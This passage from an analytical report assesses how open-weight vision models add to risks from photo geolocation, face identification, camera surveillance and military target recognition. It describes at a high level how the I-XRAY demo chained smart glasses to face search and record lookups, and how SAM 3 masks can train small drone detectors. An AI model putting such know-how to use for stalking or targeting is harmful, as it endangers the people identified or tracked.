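Although the developers withheld the weights, most of what someone would need to recreate the model was public. CLIP's weights were available, PIGEOTTO's training pictures came from existing research datasets, and the CLIP training had taken only four Nvidia A100 chips. A university group could probably have trained a close copy. Later in 2023, another group released GeoCLIP, its own photo locator built on CLIP, with public weights.

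### I-XRAY and the hosted service behind it

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, released a video in which they used Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to identify strangers. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reported that their system also found home addresses, phone numbers and family members, and that they tested it on some people without their knowledge.

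The glasses livestreamed video to Instagram. The students' program detected faces in the stream and submitted them to face search engines, chiefly PimEyes, which returned pages where the same face appeared. If a page gave a name, the program looked it up in public databases and sent the results to a phone. The students relied entirely on existing services to identify people. They connected $300 glasses to a search engine that cost $30 a month, according to Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future*.

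I-XRAY's developers said they had built it to warn people and would not release it. They withheld the code connecting its parts, and that code took them four days to write, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024). Another programmer who had seen their video could have written similar code in about a week. Withholding the code did more to stop people who can't program, though coding assistants have probably made such code easier for them to produce since.

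Withholding I-XRAY's code prevented little additional risk, because a stalker with a phone could already photograph someone and upload the picture to PimEyes by hand. I-XRAY saved a minute or two and made the search hard to notice, but these benefits were small compared with the search itself. Open weights were not essential, since PimEyes, a closed service, identified the person.

A hosted service can at least ban users. PimEyes banned the students' accounts, its director told Biometric Update in *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’*, but by then the students had made headlines. A customer who searched for one former partner and told nobody would be much harder to spot.

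### Photo location in 2025 and 2026

General multimodal models now locate photographs without special training, and the best closed ones do it much better than PIGEOTTO did. In *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on IM2GPS3k and on PAVED, a new set of 2,524 street pictures from places where people had checked in on their phones. The table also includes PIGEOTTO's result from 2023.

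| Model | Weights | IM2GPS3k: within 25 km | PAVED: within 25 km | PAVED: within 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGEOTTO | Withheld | 36.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GeoCLIP | Public | 32.2% | 24.5% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Public | 36.5% | 26.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 56.5% | 39.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Closed | 51.2% | 54.7% | 14.9% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL matches PIGEOTTO on IM2GPS3k. With some engineering, even a small open model can do better. *SpotAgent* (2026) describes a system, built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, that located 40.4% of the pictures to within 25 km. But IM2GPS3k is an old public test, and general models may have seen some of its photographs in training.

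The gap between open and closed models still looks wide at the distances that matter to a stalker, although two other benchmark papers, *Where on Earth?* (2025) and *Learning to Wander* (2026), describe it as narrow or narrowing. On PAVED, Gemini 3.0 Flash got within 500 metres of the true location about six times as often as Qwen3-VL. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller but clear gap among 25 models. On photographs like those people post on social media, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got within one kilometre 61% of the time, compared with 36% for the best open-weight model. About 85% of those photographs contained text, such as a shop sign. On street scenes from around the world, GPT-4.1 got within 100 km only 11.6% of the time.

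A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability. In Grainge and colleagues' 2025 tests, Google's open-weight Gemma 3 scored close to zero because it failed to give direct locations. When *GeoAgent* (2026) let models move through Street View before answering, Gemma 3 did better than Anthropic's closed model Claude Haiku 4.5, so it would have been wrong to judge Gemma safe from its 2025 score.

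Even the strongest models can't reliably locate a photograph to a single address. *Not Where You Think* (2026) reports a median error of 9.24 km for Gemini 3 Flash on its own set of photographs, but a mean of 521 km because a few guesses were far off. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a claimed place. It scored them with d′, which measures how well a model separates true claims from false ones and is 0 for guessing. No model reached 1, the level at which an unbiased judge would be right about 69% of the time. Models gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 83.8% of the cases where they wrongly accepted a claim, so someone who trusts such an answer could go to the wrong person's house.

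The Stanford team seem to have delayed public access to similar capabilities only briefly by withholding their model. Within months, GeoCLIP offered public weights of nearly the same quality. In Grainge and colleagues' tests, the chatbot model GPT-4o was also better than the withheld PIGEOTTO at street-level location, placing 16.3% of the IM2GPS3k pictures within one kilometre, compared with PIGEOTTO's 11.3%. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, ten months after the PIGEON paper, though Grainge and colleagues may have tested a later update.

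Closed services are also the baseline for judging any new open-weight release, and they mostly answer requests to locate photographs. GPT-4.1 placed 61% of the photographs within a kilometre, so it cannot have refused most of them. An open model that locates photographs less accurately than closed services adds little to what someone can learn from a single picture. It adds more for someone with 100,000 pictures, because a company hosting a closed model might notice that many requests.

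### Face recognition weights that anyone can download

A face recognition system needs an image encoder trained on faces and a gallery of embeddings with names attached. Good encoders have been public for years. The free software library dlib has offered one since 2017, and its author put the weights in the public domain. The widely used vision library OpenCV distributes another, SFace, under the Apache 2.0 license. The InsightFace project publishes more accurate models but licenses them only for non-commercial research, a restriction that is unlikely to deter a stalker.

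On a standard test, dlib's encoder correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person 99.38% of the time. If it errs equally often on matching and non-matching pairs, it wrongly matches about 0.6% of strangers. A search among 50 colleagues would then produce 0.3 false matches on average, and a search among a million people about 6,200. Newer encoders make far fewer mistakes, but even an old one is dangerous in a small group because it produces so few false matches. A school, an employer or an abusive ex-husband with a folder of photographs can use it to find a known person in hours of video without any company monitoring the search.

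To name a stranger, however, the user needs a gallery that already includes that person. PimEyes has spent years indexing faces on the web, and no encoder comes with such an index. Publishing one more face encoder therefore adds little risk, while publishing a large gallery with names would add a very high one. Open-weight multimodal models have a similar limit. They may identify celebrities they learned from captions once their refusals are removed, but they can't name someone who was hardly in the training data.

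### Who is allowed to name people now

AI companies still restrict face recognition in their rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid face recognition databases made without the consent of the people in them. In 2024 Anthropic published instructions for its Claude models to act as if they could not recognise faces.

Meta has more reason to reconsider, since it sells the glasses and holds the photographs. Facebook shut down its face tagging system in 2021. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (February 2026) summarised a New York Times report that Meta planned to let wearers identify people, possibly as soon as that year. It was considering identifying both people the wearer knew through a Meta platform and strangers with public accounts on a site such as Instagram. An internal document from May 2025 recommended launching at a time when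 critics "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

In June, Wired found inactive code for face recognition in the app for Meta's smart glasses. Biometric Update's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* reports that the code would turn a face into an embedding and compare it with others stored on the wearer's phone, and that Wired found the system was designed to fetch those stored embeddings from Meta's servers. Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reports that the software was on 50 million phones and that Meta removed it one day after Wired found it.

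Two families sued Meta in September, alleging that it had made embeddings from faces on Facebook and Instagram to prepare the feature. Meta calls the suit baseless. PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026) quotes the company's statement to Wired that nothing had shipped to consumers and that it had made no final decision. Meta also denied building "a universal face database".

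Meta has been able to hold this capability back for about five years, far longer than the Stanford team or the students managed, because nobody else has its photographs and the names that go with them. But it can still release the capability through a software update to the glasses. Its partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, so this could give face naming to far more people than the I-XRAY code would have reached.

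## Surveillance: what papers, patents and withdrawn datasets show

Most camera surveillance works without knowing anyone's name. Software can count a crowd, track a person from street to street by their coat, or flag someone who climbs a fence. The best-known evidence on where such software comes from is a study of research papers and patents by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2025. It shows that computer vision research is largely about people and that inventors of monitoring systems draw on that research, but it shows little about open weights. DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, two datasets that their makers withdrew in 2019, are better evidence of what happens when a developer tries to take back something it has published. Researchers kept using both in hundreds of papers.

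### How the study linked papers to patents

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, a 2023 preprint by Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, covers over 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. The papers appeared at CVPR, the field's leading conference, between 1990 and 2020, and the patents cited them. The citations came from an existing database. A manual check found that over 99% of the database's links were correct but that it missed about 22% of the real ones.

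Six people then read line by line 100 papers from the 2010s and, for each paper, one patent that cites it. They recorded the most specific kind of human data that each document's technology extracts.

| Target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Spaces such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
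| Other personal traces, such as preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
| Not stated ("images", "objects") | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human things | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to the study's headline figures, 90% of papers and 86% of patents. With samples of 100, either figure could be off by six or seven percentage points, but that wouldn't change the conclusion.

For the full corpus, the team drew up a list of 57 words and phrases that suggest surveillance and used a computer search to find patents containing at least one of them. They classed these as surveillance patents, and classed a paper as linked to surveillance if at least one such patent cited it. Of the 664 papers from the 1990s that were cited by any patent, 50%, or about 332, were linked to surveillance. Of the 2,327 from the 2010s, 79%, or about 1,838, were, which is a fivefold rise in the number of papers.

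Most of this fivefold rise comes from growth in the number of papers that patents cite for any purpose, which went up by a factor of 3.5. The shift towards surveillance contributes a factor of about 1.6. The field did turn towards surveillance, but more moderately than the fivefold figure alone suggests.

Most patented papers fed into surveillance patents, as the study defines them, at 74% of institutions and in 83% of countries with at least ten patented papers. The United States and China produced the most papers that fed into surveillance patents, and Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the leading institutions.

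### People as "objects"

Kalluri and colleagues also found that papers and patents often refer to people as objects. In one paper, "objects" covers both people's body parts and the things they handle. Another paper, on classifying objects, never mentions humans in its text, but tiny labels in its first figure include "person" and "person sitting".

The team thinks this language obscures surveillance. In 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, co-author Myra Cheng argues that it makes separating a method from its consequences for people easier. Kalluri adds that patent lawyers told the team there had been "a concerted effort" to make the usage a legal convention.

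Engineers may also have an innocent reason for using one word for both a person and a bus, since a detector finds them by the same steps. The study gives examples of the usage but doesn't count how often it occurs, so it can't show that writers generally intend to hide anything. The examples do show that a paper's title and abstract don't reliably indicate whether its method works on people. This applies to open models too. SAM 3 accepts both "person in a yellow vest" and "yellow school bus" as prompts, and Meta didn't need to build a separate surveillance feature to make that possible.

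### How broad the definition is

The list of 57 terms includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "face", "office", "street", "friend" and "recommend". A patent could qualify because it describes a fruit-picking robot's hand or contains the phrase "on the other hand". The team tested each word on ten randomly chosen patents and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. But with only ten patents per test, a word that gave false matches one time in five would show no errors in about 11% of tests.

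Counting papers instead of patents raises the figure further, because a paper counts if any patent citing it contains one of the words. By the study's totals, a little under half of the patents do. If each patent had an independent 50% chance of containing one, a paper cited by one patent would have a 50% chance of being counted, and a paper cited by three would have an 87.5% chance. The 79% therefore partly reflects how many patents cite each paper.

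Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, counted much more narrowly and got a very different result. They searched about 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 for six tasks, including face recognition, crowd counting and person re-identification (recognising the same person in footage from another camera). They found these tasks in 5.5% of the papers, and the share hardly changed over the five years. They excluded vehicle tracking and all general-purpose tasks, such as object detection, and call their estimate conservative.

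Acharya and colleagues estimate how much research is about watching people, while Kalluri and colleagues estimate how much of the patented research appears in inventions that might involve people. Acharya and colleagues' figure of 5.5% is probably too narrow for open releases, because it would exclude general tools such as SAM 3 and DINOv3, either of which could be part of a surveillance system.

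### The authors' answers

Kalluri and colleagues defend the broad definition. In the surveillance research they build on, gathering data that can be connected to a person is already surveillance, and the mere possibility of monitoring can make people afraid to speak. They also rely on uses that the researchers and inventors state themselves, so critics cannot dismiss the findings as unforeseen misuse.

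Self-driving cars are a counterexample, since they detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them. Co-author Luca Soldaini told 404 Media that these cars still record people without their consent, and that police have asked for the footage. This is a fair point about stored video, but a car could detect a pedestrian and brake without storing any. The team looked for designs that guarantee people control over their own data and found none in the 200 documents. Papers rarely discuss storage at all, so this is better evidence that researchers neglect the question than of where the data go.

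The true number could be higher or lower than the team's keyword counts. The team considers the counts lower bounds because, for a few patents, the software could read only the abstract and so could miss keywords in the rest of the text. But the search also produces false matches, which inflate the counts.

*Nature* published a commentary by Jathan Sadowski alongside the study. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which reproduces the publisher's press release, he agreed with the authors and wrote that their map reveals "an intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance by armies, police and companies. The papers and patents document this relationship well, but they don't establish whether the inventions were ever built.

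### From a citation to a camera

Companies patent many things that they never make, and an inventor may cite a paper only as background. So a citation in a patent doesn't show that anyone deployed the technology, or that the paper was essential to it.

Citations show even less about published weights. Patents cite papers, and a company with good engineers can build a method from its description. In the 1990s there were hardly any weights to download, yet half of the papers cited in patents were cited in what the study counts as surveillance patents. This suggests that withholding weights wouldn't have stopped the companies in this corpus if the papers were still published. Weights matter more to buyers without research staff, who rarely file patents.

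The corpus also ends before OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, so it can't show whether open encoders and segmentation models have since made surveillance easier or cheaper. The comparison between decades leaves out papers published after 2017, because patents take three or four years to follow a paper.

### Why Duke and Microsoft withdrew their datasets

DukeMTMC is a set of videos from eight cameras on the campus of Duke University in North Carolina. On one day in March 2014, researchers recorded 85 minutes from each camera as students walked between classes, capturing over 2,000 people. They wanted to improve software that follows people from camera to camera. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the work.

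In April 2019 a Financial Times investigation mentioned the dataset, and Duke's review board for human research looked into it. The board had approved recording in a "defined indoor space", with data available only on request. The researchers had instead filmed outdoors and put the videos on a public website, which came down on 25 April. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) gives the university's account. Carlo Tomasi, the professor responsible, apologised. In a letter to the paper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), he wrote that he had thought he was following the rules and had no interest in identifying anyone. His team had put up posters with contact details at the entrances, and nobody asked to be removed.

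Researchers in China accounted for 143 of the verified citations, or 48%. By then, the companies SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and CloudWalk had tested tracking software on DukeMTMC or datasets made from it, as had two Chinese military academies. All four companies had supplied face recognition to Chinese police, although it isn't known whether the Duke videos improved any police system. A university spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that the university had "no way of knowing" how people had used the videos.

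In 2016, Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million photographs of nearly 100,000 people, collected from the web without asking them. Most of the people were supposed to be celebrities, but the dataset also included journalists and critics of surveillance, such as the writer Shoshana Zuboff. The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a republished Financial Times report, names IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba, SenseTime and Megvii among the dataset's users. Microsoft took the dataset down days after the Financial Times' first report in April 2019, saying it did so because "the research challenge is over".

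### What researchers did after the withdrawal

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) searched for remaining copies of the datasets and read a 20% sample of the papers that cited the datasets or their derivatives.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | No copy found | On Academic Torrents and Archive.org |
| Derived datasets still online with original pictures | 2 | 5 |
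| GitHub projects offering models trained on it | None found | 20 |
| Papers from 2020 that used it, in the 20% sample | 73 | 54 |

Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 papers for DukeMTMC and 270 for MS-Celeb-1M in the first full year after the withdrawals. The true figures are probably higher, because the team could not find every derived dataset. The count also excludes companies and governments that used the data without publishing.

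Derived datasets account for most of the continued use, and taking down the original did little to limit them. DukeMTMC-ReID, for example, consists of pictures of single pedestrians, which software can crop automatically from the original video. An earlier post by the same researchers, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found 135 papers that used Duke data after June 2019, at least 116 of them through derived sets.

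Respectable institutions helped keep the data in circulation. A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M as training data for a face recognition contest at a major conference in 2019. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), a study of what inclusion in such a dataset means for a person, also used that version to make its test realistic.

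The trained models are even harder to recall, because a model's weights keep working after the photographs are gone and nobody can tell from the output which pictures were used to train it. MS-Celeb-1M's terms allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 18 projects that used licences permitting commercial use for models trained on it. Some programmers wrote in online forums that everyone assumes a dataset's licence doesn't bind the models trained on it, because the alternative would be inconvenient.

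*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, whereas Peng and colleagues had earlier found 21. Use may have declined, but the later count relied on a simple web search for the dataset's name, which would miss projects that use a derived set under another name.

Withdrawal may still have had some effect. The original Duke videos became hard to find, and nobody knows how many papers would have used the datasets if they had stayed online. Peng and colleagues also blame the datasets' continued use on the way they were withdrawn. Microsoft didn't ask anyone to stop using its pictures, and Duke's reasons reached the public mainly through a student newspaper. A clear request, backed by conferences that reject papers using the data, would probably influence academics, who need to publish, but it wouldn't stop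 a police supplier that already has the files. Withdrawing open weights has the same limitation, since people copy, compress and fine-tune them just as they cropped the Duke videos.

### A thousand cameras on one chip

Current open models could add to surveillance by searching pictures much faster than a person can. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds to search a picture on one H200 chip, or about 33 pictures a second. At that rate, one chip could check 1,000 cameras twice a minute and search 2.88 million pictures a day. A guard who needed two seconds for each picture would take 1,600 hours, or 200 eight-hour shifts, to search the same number.

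This is the best case for the operator. It leaves out the equipment to collect and decode video from 1,000 cameras, and the permission to connect to them. It also assumes a single phrase, and each further phrase repeats part of the work. Many people would cross a camera's view between two samples, since a person walks about 40 metres in 30 seconds. Following them continuously takes far more computing. SAM 3.1 needs about one H100 chip for each live camera, or roughly 1,000 chips for 1,000 cameras.

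If the model wrongly reported a match in one picture out of 1,000 (an invented but plausible rate), the operator would also get 2,880 false alarms a day, or two a minute, and someone would have to check them. Even a correct match gives only a mask. Naming the person requires face recognition, and the EU restricts its live use by police in public places.

Older detectors with fixed categories already count people and cars, often on much cheaper chips, so SAM 3 adds almost nothing for those tasks. It adds more when the operator wants to find something no detector has been trained to recognize, such as "person carrying a placard". Radford and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about CLIP.

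The comparison with closed services is less reassuring here than it was for photo location. Reka's hosted version of SAM 3.1 starts at $0.002 a picture, so processing 2.88 million pictures a day would cost $5,760 a day, and Reka could notice a customer who searched street cameras for placards around the clock. With downloaded weights, the operator pays for a chip and electricity, and nobody else sees the searches. Open weights therefore add to the risk of mass surveillance mostly by making it cheaper and easier to hide. A government that can build its own models gains little from this, but a small police force, a private security firm or a large landlord might gain a lot.

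### Tying a model to a working system

The evidence above doesn't tie any particular open segmentation, tracking or vision-language model to a working surveillance system in 2025 or 2026. The patents are too old, the dataset counts cover research papers, and the camera calculation describes what someone could do. The GitHub projects come closest, because they offered face recognition models ready for anyone to put into a product. However, Peng and colleagues could not trace them into particular products.

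Outsiders would find it hard to establish that a surveillance system uses an openly released model, because a contract for cameras may name the supplier but not the models inside. SAM 2's Apache 2.0 licence helps a little, because anyone who distributes a copy of the model must include the licence, and the legal notices in a camera's software could therefore reveal that it contains SAM 2. But a supplier that runs the model on its own servers doesn't distribute it, so it needs no such notice. A city buying a camera system could find out more directly by making a list of the system's models a condition of the contract.

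## Military target recognition with open vision models

Automatic target recognition software finds military objects in images, classifies them and tracks them. Armies have long worked on it, and engineers can now start from free detectors made for everyday photographs. The best-documented public example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin that labels parts of American and allied warships. Researchers in California trained an open detector on it, and the detector did well on similar pictures but poorly on others. Ukrainian companies also build on open vision software, but reports from the war rarely name a model. Open detectors have probably helped small weapons makers more than large armies. Newer releases such as SAM 3 mainly make it cheaper to label training pictures.

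### The Zhousidun dataset

In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, came across a dataset called Zhousidun on Roboflow, a website for sharing labelled images. The name means "Zeus's Shield", the Chinese term for the US Navy's Aegis combat system. The dataset has 608 images of destroyers and frigates, with rectangles around parts of that system. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) traced most of the photographs to news and military outlets and found that the satellite images were screenshots from Google Earth.

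The uploader's username suggested a link to ShanghaiTech University, but the team couldn't tell who had made the dataset or why. They thought its creator could be a university researcher, a navy scientist or a student hoping for a job in the defence industry. They suspect somebody published it by accident.

To find out what such data could do, they trained YOLOv8, a version of the small, fast YOLO detector, on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51. They also tested it on computer-generated views of a destroyer at sea, from angles like those of a small drone or a satellite. Two of their measures are

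precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all labelled parts in the images

The third, mean average precision, combines the two and runs from 0 to 1.

| Test images | Mean average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 images from the dataset | 0.926 | Not given | Not given |
| Computer-generated, all angles | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Computer-generated, oblique angles | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
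| Computer-generated, near-vertical angles | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

For every 100 labelled parts in the computer-generated images, the model would find about 26 and raise about four false alarms. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it has "limited targeting capabilities in the real world" and that militaries would be unlikely to field it. They expect that real images and better training methods could turn it into a strong detector, but they didn't test this.

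The score of 0.926 probably overstates the model's performance, because the test images came from the same sources as the training images and mostly show the same class of ship. The lower scores may understate it, since a model trained on photographs can do poorly on computer graphics from any angle.

The team chose YOLOv8 partly because they doubt that any state has better models than the public ones. They offer no evidence from inside a military, and they note that newer public designs beat YOLO by at least 17% on standard tests. Their claim is still plausible for the basic designs, which researchers publish quickly. The claim doesn't extend to training data, which most organisations guard closely and the team considers increasingly decisive.

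Some researchers publish data with obvious military uses. The South China Morning Post's *China opens world's largest ship data set* (2026) describes the release of a dataset meant to help with all-weather surveillance at sea. The Chinese researchers did not explain why they had released it or comment on military applications.

### Cheaper labels for small detectors

SAM 3 is too large for the cheap computer on a small drone, which needs a detector or segmentation model with far fewer weights. Training such a model requires labelled images, which SAM 3 can help produce. A developer types a phrase, collects the masks that SAM 3 returns and has someone discard the bad ones. The developer then trains the small model on the remaining masks, after which it runs without SAM 3.

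Researchers began trying SAM on aerial images soon after its first version came out. *Segment anything, from space?* (2023) examined whether it could reduce the cost of outlining objects in overhead images by hand. *Seg-CycleGAN* (2024) used SAM similarly for ships, giving it the rectangles from existing ship datasets and training a ship segmentation model on the resulting masks. Its developers judged the masks fairly accurate, because ships usually differ in colour and texture from the water around them.

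In *Exploring SAM Supervision for Fine-Grained UAV Target Segmentation under Data Scarcity*, Tran (2026) used SAM 3 to label pictures of drones taken from other drones. The experiment used about 8,000 pictures, 90% of them for training. Tran measured the masks by intersection over union (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. Two masks of 100 pixels each that share 90 pixels have an IoU of 90/110, or about 0.82.

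SAM 3 scored 0.820 using prompts such as "drone" and "quadcopter", without training on the dataset. A network with 2.69 million weights, less than a three-hundredth of SAM 3's size, scored 0.794 when trained only on masks that SAM 3 generated. The same network scored 0.816, or 0.022 higher, when trained on the dataset's own labels.

Tran also had SAM 3 outline each drone a second time in a close-up crop. The scores fell to 0.666 for SAM 3 and 0.600 for the small network. Tran blames the drop on the dataset's coarse labels, which leave out thin parts such as landing gear that the new masks include. This may be right, but Tran supports it with example pictures rather than another measurement.

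SAM 3 mainly saves labour. If a person needs one minute to outline a drone (an invented figure), labelling 7,200 training pictures takes 120 hours. SAM 3 would need under four minutes on an H200 chip, although someone should still check the masks. It saves less time for YOLO detectors, which usually learn from rectangles that a person can draw in a few seconds.

Work like Tran's also has civilian and defensive uses. The paper lists navigation, collision avoidance, aerial surveillance and airspace monitoring. Airports need to spot drones near their runways, and soldiers need to spot drones that are about to attack them. The same labelling method would work for other objects that SAM 3 recognises, but probably less well for particular types of military vehicle, since SAM 3 did poorly on specialist images in Meta's own tests.

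### Defence researchers' tests of open detectors

Military laboratories, like universities, publish research on detection. Gupta and colleagues' list of 76 papers on ship detection and similar subjects includes work from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and China's National University of Defense Technology.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tests how well public models detect and recognise targets without military training data. The European team came from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the arms makers Kongsberg and Rheinmetall, and several other companies and institutes. They ran six versions of YOLO and two detectors from the DETR family on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles. A European defence project had filmed these at a military site in France and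 a testing facility in Norway. The footage is private, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it.

The best model, RT-DETR, reached an average precision of nearly 30 out of 100, and every model struggled with small objects filmed from the air. The team counted all vehicles as one category, which made the task easier than telling a tank from a lorry. Fine-tuning the models on VisDrone, a public set of drone pictures of Chinese cities, improved their results on aerial images but worsened their results on images taken from the ground.

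Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is "still crucial". An army therefore can't simply download one of these detectors and expect it to recognise targets reliably. The study may understate what the best open models can do, because the team did not test SAM 3 or the larger versions of one DETR model.

Open-vocabulary models might reduce the need for such training. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a system built on a public detector that lets the user specify what to look for. In one example, it picks out two medical trucks from a group of similar ordinary trucks. An army could use this to avoid hitting the medical trucks, but one example is not enough to estimate an error rate. The developers designed the system to let them swap in better detectors as they came out, so a civilian release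 could improve a military system with little extra work.

Some researchers also publish models specifically for target recognition. In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) released a model for radar images and its training set of about 180,000 images. This model would be a more natural starting point for radar work than SAM 3, which Meta built for ordinary photographs and video.

### Reports from the war in Ukraine

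These papers describe experiments, and a company that tests a detector may never put it in a product. The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence about fielded systems.

CSIS, a think tank in Washington, based *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It found that Ukrainian engineers increasingly reuse open computer vision models to save time and money, which is especially attractive for drones that the army expects to lose. Companies train small models on small datasets so that they can update them quickly. People still decide whether to attack. The companies also encrypt the finished software to stop Russia copying it from captured drones. They seem to regard their own improvements to the public models as the part to keep secret.

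NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use an autonomous drone made by The Fourth Law. The drone's software takes over for the last part of the flight. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company, says it recognises images with simple tools, very different from the large models that run in data centres. NPR does not name the model the software uses.

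*Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports a Ukrainian intelligence statement that Russia's V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself. The article doesn't identify the vision model, and its source is Russia's opponent in the war.

*开源软件+商用硬件，成就俄乌战场“AI无人机”* (2026), an article in the Chinese aviation newspaper 中国航空报, reports that Russian and Ukrainian AI drones mainly use lightweight open detectors such as YOLO. This is plausible because YOLO is free, fast and widely used in industry, but the claim is too general to establish which detector any particular drone carries.

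Military use of drones with AI features has grown quickly from a low level. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described Russia and Ukraine as racing to develop such drones. Fakti.bg's *Modern warfare! The Ukrainian army seeks to use drones*, which relays a Business Insider report, later counted more than 70 AI and machine vision systems in Ukrainian use.

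### Redmon leaves, and YOLO continues

Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, gave up computer vision research in February 2020 because of how people were using it. He had introduced the detector in 2016 as a graduate student. The 2018 paper on its third version already included a sarcastic remark that the military, one of the field's funders, had "never done anything horrible like killing lots of people with new technology" (quoted in Import AI, 2018). Redmon also wrote that researchers had a duty to consider the harm their work might do and reduce it, according to The Decoder.

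He announced his decision on Twitter during an argument about NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that had begun asking researchers to describe the social effects of their work. He wrote that he had loved the research, but the "military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore" (*Code No Evil*).

Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) describes objections to his decision. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto argued that predicting social effects is difficult and best left to specialists. Redmon replied that difficulty was a bad excuse for leaving it to other people. Kevin Zakka, then a student at Stanford, thought Redmon could have done more good by staying and using his reputation to raise awareness. Others suggested that he work only on medical images.

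Zakka's objection looks strong in hindsight, because Redmon's departure did little to slow YOLO. A fourth version appeared about two months later, as Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020) reported. By 2026 Liezenga and colleagues were testing versions 5, 8, 9, 10 and 11 on military footage. The design was public, many people knew how to improve it, and companies wanted it. Redmon may have persuaded some researchers to avoid military work, but nobody seems to have measured this effect. His departure did end his own involvement, which was the reason he gave for leaving.

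### Meta's exceptions for the American military

Meta's licence terms for Llama prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses, according to Mobile World Live. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, including Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir.

In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs at the time, gave the company's reasons. He expected the world to settle on an open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, and wanted that standard to be American rather than Chinese. His examples of uses ranged from summarising aircraft maintenance documents to planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

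Clegg's argument offers a reason the US government might want American models to spread, but not an account of how the United States would keep a military advantage from weights that China can also download. Any advantage would have to come from better data, computers and engineers, or from closer cooperation with Meta.

Meta's defence work later went beyond Llama. In May 2025 Anduril announced that it and Meta would develop mixed-reality headsets for American soldiers. Yet Meta's licences for DINOv3 and SAM 3, released later that year, prohibit military uses.

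These positions are legally compatible, because Meta can offer a chosen customer different terms from those in its public licence. It could let the US Army use SAM 3 and keep the ban for everyone else. Such a ban works more as a way for Meta to choose which militaries may lawfully use its models than as a refusal to take part in war.

Meta's choices are harder to explain as a response to risk, since its terms allow military use of Muse Glimmer but not of SAM 3, the less versatile model. Differences in legal advice or business strategy might be a better explanation.

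### What large and small forces gain

A common defence of open release is that capable states would build these tools anyway. This is convincing for countries such as the United States and China, which can pay engineers to train a detector from published methods. A detector without military data is also of limited use to them, as Liezenga and colleagues found.

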